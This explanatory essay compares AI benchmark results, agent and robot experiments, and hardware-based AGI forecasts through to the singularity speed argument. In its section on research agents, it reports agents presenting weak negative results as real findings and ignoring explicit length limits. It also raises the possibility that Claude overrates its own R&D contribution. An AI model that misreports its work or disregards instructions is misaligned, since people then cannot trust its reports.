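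The two results came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the current state of the game and passes on its moves. It also determines what the model keeps from earlier turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's internal reasoning from turn to turn and condense the earlier conversation when it gets too long.

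The table shows results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
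| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher scores didn't come from more computation. Where the model solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

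In July, OpenAI had similarly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official one.

Differences between harnesses make progress easy to overstate. News reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its own coverage made this mistake. Astra's score in the Standard harness, 62.7%, is still about eight times Sol's. In such comparisons, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts any change to what an agent sees or is allowed to do as a different environment, even when the underlying task is the same.

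Neither harness exactly matches the conditions human players had. They remember their earlier reasoning, which makes the Provider Adapter seem fairer, but they had no notepad. ARC Prize reports both scores and believes that a truly general system should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

In the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to keep track of the parts of a mechanism and the order in which to move them.

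Brains are still much cheaper to run. The 99.9% result cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at a game, excluding bonuses. At ordinary electricity prices, the energy a brain uses during one attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

### Nearly finished work

Office work is messier than an ARC-AGI-3 game, whose rules never change. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old web portal. It must read a tutorial, find the right amount on messy receipts, and trace the order through emails and bank records. It also has to notice a new email that changes the task and ask the user about an inconsistency.

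The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. An agent's partial score is the share of checkpoints it passes, and full completion requires passing all of them. Epoch AI's chart of the results uses full completion. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8%, but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

Full completion is much rarer because an agent must pass every checkpoint. If it had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints independently, it would complete only a quarter of the tasks. In practice, mistakes tend to occur together, because one missed email can cause several checkpoints to fail. The agents lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. They rarely had trouble clicking the right buttons or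 writing code. On an older version of the test, with tasks that take a person about two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%.

Steel.dev, a website that tracks results, lists higher scores for newer models:

| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, a co-developer | 31.4% | 68.3% |
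| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its maker | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its maker | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for its run. Anthropic's figures, which Vellum repeats, show Claude Opus 5 fully completing 39.6% of the tasks, eight percentage points more than in Snorkel AI's run. The best of these systems probably finish between 30% and 40% of the tasks without a mistake.

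Errors are a bigger problem than slowness on computer-use tasks, since finishing quickly saves little time if the result is wrong. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, less than half the human median for the full set, and got a partial score of 72.6%.

More computation can help turn nearly correct work into fully correct work. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives results for GPT-6 Astra on auditing tasks at five levels of reasoning effort. The average time rose from 3 minutes at the lowest level to 25 minutes at the highest, and the partial score rose from 85.7% to 95.8%. The share of attempts that met the strict standard tripled, from 23.6% to 71.1%.

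Several companies released stronger models in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, according to the company's figures in FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the test than the one in the table above. Scores on other tests remain much lower. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's own comparison gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9% and Fable 5.2 51.4%.

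### Questions without an answer key

Research is harder to score than an expense claim, which is either correct or not, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues took two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for graphics chips, and full access to a computer and the web. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

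The agents did all the programming without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the original authors, but they tested them on small data sets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same direction. They also ignored explicit length limits, and neither paper met the conference's technical requirements.

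Faster hardware or a bigger budget probably would not have helped. The agents rushed through the early exploration within hours, stopped with hours left, and spent less than half of the $3,000, although the researchers had encouraged them to use the rest.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that the first agents' software caused the failures.

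Other results look better for AI systems. In 2025, a paper by the automated system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop whose reviewers didn't know who had written it. The company Intology reported that a major language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, which had some human help with the manuscript. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and conference decisions depend heavily on chance. Researchers who have spent months on a question are better placed to judge an answer to it. The two rejections are therefore stronger evidence about systems from mid-2026, although newer models may do better.

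### Physical skills

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing and moving feel effortless because the brain does the work unconsciously. Zheng and Meister left most of this work out of their figure of ten bits per second.

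*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated and real robots without being specially trained to do so. It performed very well in simulation, succeeding more than 97% of the time on one set of tabletop tasks, although each attempt took nearly an hour.

The results on eight real robots depended heavily on the task. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, folded cloth in two of four, and succeeded in nine of 23 attempts at navigating and searching for things. It never managed to insert a plug. It was sometimes surprisingly resourceful. When a two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, the camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the opening. The model moved the other arm until that arm's camera could see it, then put the flower in.

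Latency matters on a real robot because, unlike a paused simulation, the world keeps changing while the model works out its next move. On a humanoid robot, deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and a single attempt at picking something up and dropping it elsewhere lasted over an hour. Motors can overheat in that time. In simulation, letting the model take up to ten times as many steps as usual roughly tripled its success on one difficult set of tasks. Extra attempts are much riskier on a real robot, which can damage itself or knock something over.

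A faster controller can take over some of the work. In one experiment, a small robot model completed 6.9% of a set of simulated tasks by itself, and GPT-6 Astra completed 15.6%. When the small model proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra checked them four at a time, they completed 25.8%. But speed wouldn't fix every mistake. In a simulated task that involved hanging mugs on pegs, GPT-6 Astra treated a mug as hung because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image, and the mug ended up on the table.

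Robots can be much more reliable on a narrow job. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This work is probably much easier than working in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the same kinds of parts keep arriving in the same place.

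### Learning from few examples

People can often learn a new task from one or two demonstrations. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than successful human players needed, so AI systems no longer seem to be behind people at this kind of learning.

The comparison leaves out how much each had already learned. Someone reading 238 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about two billion words in 50 years. Large language models typically train on more than ten trillion tokens, thousands of times as much text. People also learn by looking, touching and talking, and they inherit something from evolution, but the whole genome holds less than a gigabyte.

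A model may also be unable to apply what it learns from examples to other tasks. Before most of the simulated tests in the robot study, GPT-6 Astra could examine recorded demonstrations and write itself notes and small programs. On four humanoid tasks, this raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. In another test, one of the five groups of tasks had no demonstrations, so the model had to rely on notes from the other four. It did worst on that group. The notes mostly described particular tasks and movements, so they were less useful when the task changed.

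### Whether general intelligence has arrived

GPT-6 Astra launched amid a claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, which took most of the attention, according to The Next Web. In its announcement, OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove a model was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed the claim that AGI had arrived, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*.

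Part of the disagreement is about definitions. ARC Prize would call a system AGI only if it could learn everything that people can learn, with no more effort than people need. Folding cloth and inserting plugs are human skills, so GPT-6 Astra clearly doesn't meet this definition. This standard is very high, since no individual could acquire every human skill either. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition allows for some failures, but a system that finishes about a third of OSWorld 2.0's office tasks without a mistake probably doesn't meet it yet.

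General cognition, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks including unfamiliar ones, is a matter of degree. The best AI systems have a great deal of it when they work with text, code and simple games. They have less when a job takes days and nobody has specified what a good result looks like, and even less when they have to control a robot's hands.

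## Forecasts that dated human-level AI by hardware speed

Long before AI systems could write working programs or play unfamiliar games, several researchers tried to predict when machines would match people. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the historical trend in computing power per dollar to find the year when a computer that fast would be affordable.

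### Reading a date off the curve

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he concluded that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, since nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer for work that any person can do. The computing power that $1,000 could buy grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. It doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and, by his reckoning, every 12 months in the late 1990s.

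Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* uses Apple's iBook, a new laptop in 1999, as its example of a cheap machine. The iBook cost $1,600 and did more than 500 MIPS, or about 300 MIPS per $1,000. By our calculation, reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 from there takes a little over 18 doublings. They would end in about 2017 if each took 12 months, in 2026 if each took 18 months, and in 2036 if each took two years. Moravec's own date was the 2020s.

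Even a large error in the brain estimate changes the forecast date by relatively few years. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg roughly counted spikes and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. That adds fewer than seven doublings, which would delay the date by under seven years at the fastest pace of doubling and about 13 at the slowest.

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he described how they had changed.

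| Forecast made | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |

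For the first two dates, he assumed a national effort like the Apollo programme or the nuclear weapons laboratories. When no such effort came, he instead estimated when ordinary buyers could afford the hardware. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 because he switched to scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

These dates are for hardware, but critics have sometimes read them as dates for AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec cites his 1988 book *Mind Children* and predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Commenters on the essay checked the book and found that 2010 was the date for the supercomputer, if the trend continued. Elsewhere in the book, Moravec expects "human equivalence" in 40 years, which would be 2028. In *Rise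 of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some 20 years after his date for the hardware.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, was more definite. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges converse with it by text and can't tell it from a person. In 2005 he put the singularity, when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times, at around 2045. He keeps both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he calculates that a dollar had come to buy about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, a doubling every 16 months. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) also started from estimates of the brain's processing power, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

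### Why software was supposed to follow

Moravec's main evidence was the history of robot vision. At 1 MIPS, a computer could track a white line; at 10 MIPS, it could follow a patch of grey shades; and at 100 MIPS, it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space.

He also attributed the disappointment with AI to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990 computers became far cheaper, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines for more people instead of faster ones, so each program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Then the power available to a typical program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Chess programs were an exception and had improved steadily, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

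Moravec also did not expect people to write all the software by hand. The genome has only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so he concluded that learning must shape most of the brain. Programs that recognised printed letters had used hand-made rules in the 1980s, but by the time he was writing, the newest ones learned everything from examples. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would learn from large training sets and copy the results into every robot. Companies now train and distribute language models in much this way.

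Kurzweil appeals to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. He also expects progress in understanding the brain to help. His law explains the falling price of computing reasonably well, but it is much less clear why it should predict when computers will gain a particular ability, such as conversation.

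### What the money bought

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second, several years ahead of his 1988 forecast and at a lower price. Yudkowsky gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached that speed, but by Moravec's account several had done so by the early 2000s. In 2017 Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card offered about 11 trillion FLOP/s for $699, 13 years before the date Moravec had given for a $1,000 personal computer of similar speed.

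His 1998 forecast was also close. Nvidia's RTX 5080, launched in January 2025 at $999, has a peak of about 56 trillion FLOP/s at 32-bit precision and over 100 trillion at 16-bit, so it meets his figure of 100 trillion only at the lower precision. It reaches full speed only on highly parallel arithmetic, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. A typical home computer reaches about 5 trillion FLOP/s, a twentieth of his figure.

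Memory fell much further behind. Moravec noticed that computers tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and he thought the brain fitted this pattern, with 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, less than 1/6,000 of his memory estimate for the brain.

Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. In 1999 he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $4,000 computer to match it in 2019. In 2025, the same sum adjusted for inflation would have bought about seven RTX 5080 graphics cards, whose combined peak speed at 32-bit precision is a fiftieth of his figure for the brain.

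The largest machines passed all these estimates. The table uses Linpack scores from the TOP500 list.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | First machine to reach it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, Japan | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, United States | 2005 |
| Middle of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, United States | 2008 |
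| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Tianhe-2, China | 2013 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ | Summit, United States | 2018 |

LineShine, at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is 22,000 times as fast as Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's speed. On the middle estimate, Roadrunner matched the brain in 2008, 12 years before GPT-3 and 15 years before GPT-4. Moravec foresaw part of this delay, because he expected the owners of such machines to use them for physics. But even devoting Roadrunner to AI would not have been enough, because a computer that only matches the brain's speed has just the power to run a mind that has already learned.

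### The cost of a lifetime's learning

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train an AI instead of just running it. She compared this with several quantities from biology, which she called biological anchors. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, the amount of computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to

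10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

A computer that only matches the brain's speed would also need those 32 years. Finishing in 100 days takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and no machine on the TOP500 list reached that speed until 2018.

In a passage of Yudkowsky's dialogue quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy accuses Moravec of ignoring training. The criticism is fair for Moravec's hardware dates, but less so for his picture of how robots would learn. If a robot's brain does 10¹⁴ operations per second, a factory computer 1,000 times as fast would do about 9 × 10²³ operations in 100 days, which is close to the lifetime anchor.

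Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the anchor. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, or 20 times the anchor, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, or 500 times the anchor. Training GPT-4 on Roadrunner would have taken more than 600 years. LineShine could do the same number of operations in about three and a half months at its Linpack speed.

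These ratios are only as reliable as the brain estimate they use. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime of brain computation takes 10²² FLOP, which GPT-3's training had already exceeded tenfold. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range, it takes 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4's training fell short of that, and Grok 4's used five times as much.

On the middle estimate, at least, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to produce a machine that could do everything an adult can. GPT-4's 50% time horizon was only about three and a half minutes. One likely reason is that current training methods get less out of each operation than a brain does. Another is that the anchor counts only what one brain does after birth and leaves out the evolution that made it good at learning. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Even so, it was a fair guide to the scale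 of training at which broad abilities appeared, since GPT-4 could write, translate and program much better than any earlier system.

A language model may take far less computation to run than a brain, although training one takes far more than the lifetime anchor suggests. The Qwen model described earlier needs about 44 billion FLOPs per token, so at 100 tokens per second it uses 4.4 trillion FLOP/s. That is less than half of even Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain.

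### Why Cotra's date looks late

Cotra put more weight on anchors based on the computation that would be needed to train a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. That amount depends on the horizon, which is how long the network has to act before it can learn whether it did well. If each example lasts a day instead of a second, training on the same number of examples takes 86,400 times as much computation. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years.

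Her highest anchor was the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, at least 10¹⁷ times as much as the lifetime anchor. She weighted the anchors, projected how much computation developers could afford each year, and allowed for better algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Open Philanthropy used "transformative" for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

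Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributed most of the forecast's error to its assumption about algorithmic progress. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Epoch's data with the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it. Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%, a tripling. Together with longer training runs, this faster progress made effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

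Effective compute would take nearly 22 years to increase by a factor of a trillion if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

The low figure came mainly from one study of image recognition. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, the 2012 network, with about 44 times less computation, so the amount needed had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly than a broad ability. Later research found that efficiency gains vary by a factor of ten between tasks and tend to be faster on hard ones, where more is left to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

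Even a perfect estimate of the brain would not have corrected this error. But nobody can judge Cotra's date yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and 2052 is a long way off. Alexander compares her date with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is still open too.

### Can a brain be used to date AI?

The oldest objection is that faster hardware doesn't by itself produce better software. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that programs tend to grow bloated and use up each gain in processor speed, while remaining as brittle as before. This was a good description of software that people write line by line. It applies less well to neural networks, where the training program can be fairly short and the abilities come from billions of learned parameters. More hardware does improve those abilities, within limits.

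In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked a different part of Kurzweil's case. Kurzweil had estimated that the part of the genome describing the brain would compress to about 25 million bytes, comparable to a million lines of code, and took this as a sign that engineers could master the brain's design. Myers objected that the genome specifies molecules and is not a program for a brain. A brain forms through many interactions between growing cells, which nobody can work out from the sequence alone. Kurzweil replied that he had meant only to show how much information the design contains. Myers was right that a small genome doesn't make the brain easy to copy, and researchers still can't fully reproduce a worm with 302 neurons. But language models became capable without anyone copying a brain, so his objection doesn't rule out AI by other means.

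Yudkowsky makes a more general criticism. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be charted reliably. The brain can't be used to estimate the third, because evolution and engineers use very different methods. Similarly, nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers use about 20 watts, even though the brain does.

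He is confident that good engineers could build a mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything we do in half a second can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. A processor can do billions in that time, so it has the advantage on tasks that require many steps in sequence. The argument is sound for those tasks, but it is unknown how much of human thinking consists of them.

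In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended giving computing power the most attention. He argued that hardware was the biggest source of change because the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers can keep making discoveries, so labour may matter a great deal without growing. She doubted that the older alpha-beta search could match DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computing power.

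Alexander thinks events have mostly favoured Cotra's method. Developers got better AI by building huge data centres, and no new paradigm has replaced neural networks. But he also credits Yudkowsky with correctly expecting earlier dates than hers. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) calls this too generous. Tiny worms called nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and their nervous systems have little to do with how people became intelligent. Alexander answers that removing the extreme anchors barely changes the result. The paper replies that if a method produces such an anchor, there is little reason to trust its other estimates.

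The two also disagree about reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. Alexander treats them as a modest change, while *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* sees the kind of shift Yudkowsky had warned about, because they made progress depend less on training compute. The critics have the stronger argument about precise dates, because a forecast that can move by decades when one poorly measured input changes can't support a date like 2052, though it is useful for working out what matters.

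### Does computing power set the pace?

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress depends on the computer each researcher has, we shouldn't dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. He also asked why Moravec assumed that AI as a whole was short of computing power. Moravec's examples, such as vision, speech and chess, came from fields that needed fast machines. Many researchers had avoided those fields for that reason and worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge.

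Moravec replied that under existing conditions computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". He illustrated this with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers, each with a computer that doubles in power every year, reach human-level AI in year 20. If the same budget goes to ten researchers with machines 100 times as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 14. But ten people probably couldn't make all the necessary discoveries by then, because progress also takes trial, error and luck. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous machines. He also suggested that Microsoft or another company might one day give its researchers much more computing power. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI.

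Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. The development of language models suggests that he and Hanson were both partly right. AI did need vast amounts of knowledge, but a large enough computer could extract much of it from text, so people didn't have to encode it by hand.

Chess gives a rough measure of how much hardware and software each contribute, and which matters more seems to depend on the standard of play. Paul Christiano, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, described tests that compared Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, with a much later version of Stockfish. The newer software would have cut the computing cost of winning the 1995 championship about fiftyfold, while newer hardware running the old software would have cut it far more than a thousandfold. But no realistic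 amount of hardware would have brought the old program up to the 2015 standard.

The history of language models is similar. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that its advantage grows as developers use more computation. The transformer would have helped much less on the small machines of the 1990s, so part of what we count as progress in software depended on faster hardware. The benefit of faster hardware also depended on software, because an LSTM would have wasted much of the computation that went into GPT-4.

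## The argument from faster machines to a singularity

Forecasts based on the brain's speed predict the year when machines will match people. Some writers expect much faster progress after that, because machines could then take over designing their successors. They call the result a singularity, although they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### What "singularity" has meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no definite value, often because it grows without limit near that point. The expression 1/(36 − t) equals 1 when t is 35, 10 when t is 35.9 and 100 when t is 35.99, but has no value when t is 36. Exponential growth has no singularity, because a quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

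In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing. They had discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The remark was about technology in general, not intelligent machines.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the process an "intelligence explosion".

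The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to this prospect in 1983, and a later essay made it popular. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create beings with greater-than-human intelligence, and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Ray Kurzweil used the word for a broader change, in which technology of all kinds improves faster and faster and people merge with it. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave the date as 2045.

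The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three uses of the word "singularity" in *The Singularity*. In the loose sense, it means technological change so rapid that nobody can predict the consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite at a definite moment. Chalmers uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

"Computational singularity" has no settled definition. It could mean an intelligence explosion in computers, or just hardware parity, when a computer matches some estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, as Roadrunner did in 2008.

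### The speed argument

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out an argument that, unlike Good's, requires machines only to become faster, not more intelligent. Suppose a team of AI programs doing research takes 18 months to double the speed of computers, and then runs on the new computers. The programs now think twice as fast, so they do the same amount of work for the next doubling in nine months. The doubling after that takes four and a half months.

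| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 2nd | 9 | 27 | 4 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 31.5 | 8 |
| 4th | 2.25 | 33.75 | 16 |
| 10th | 0.035 (about a day) | 35.96 | 1,024 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 36 months. At the end of each doubling, the speed is 36/(36 − t) times the starting speed, where t is the number of months since the start, and it becomes infinite at month 36. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short 1996 version starts with a doubling time of two years, so it reaches infinite speed after four.

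Chalmers accepts that physics prevents any machine from becoming infinitely fast, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limits. Starting from human speed, even ten doublings would let a machine do three years of a person's thinking in about a day. So the practical question is how many quick doublings could happen before something slows them down.

The series requires three things. The researchers must be machines themselves, so that faster computers make them think faster. Every step of their work must speed up along with their thinking. No doubling can require more work than the one before.

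### How much of the research machines do

Engineers have for decades used computers to design better computers. This helped them simulate and check their designs, but it didn't make the engineers think faster. By Moravec's figures, the time computing power takes to double fell by half over about half a century, whereas in the speed argument it halves with every doubling.

AI systems now do some of this research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point but was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI.

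In September Anthropic published an index of how much Claude contributes to its AI research and development. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. An AI that "collaborates" does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, an AI that "leads" does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

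Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and Claude produced the ratings. According to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude judged the level of automation. A model might rate its own contribution too generously, but the rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for this to explain fully, unless the ratings became much more generous over those six months.

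The index also doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a task that a person would have finished just as quickly. If the 26% represented a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

### The steps that take as long as before

That calculation is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, and the rest goes k times as fast, then

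total gain = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast, and doing it 100 times as fast makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast. The overall speedup stays below ten times however fast the rest becomes.

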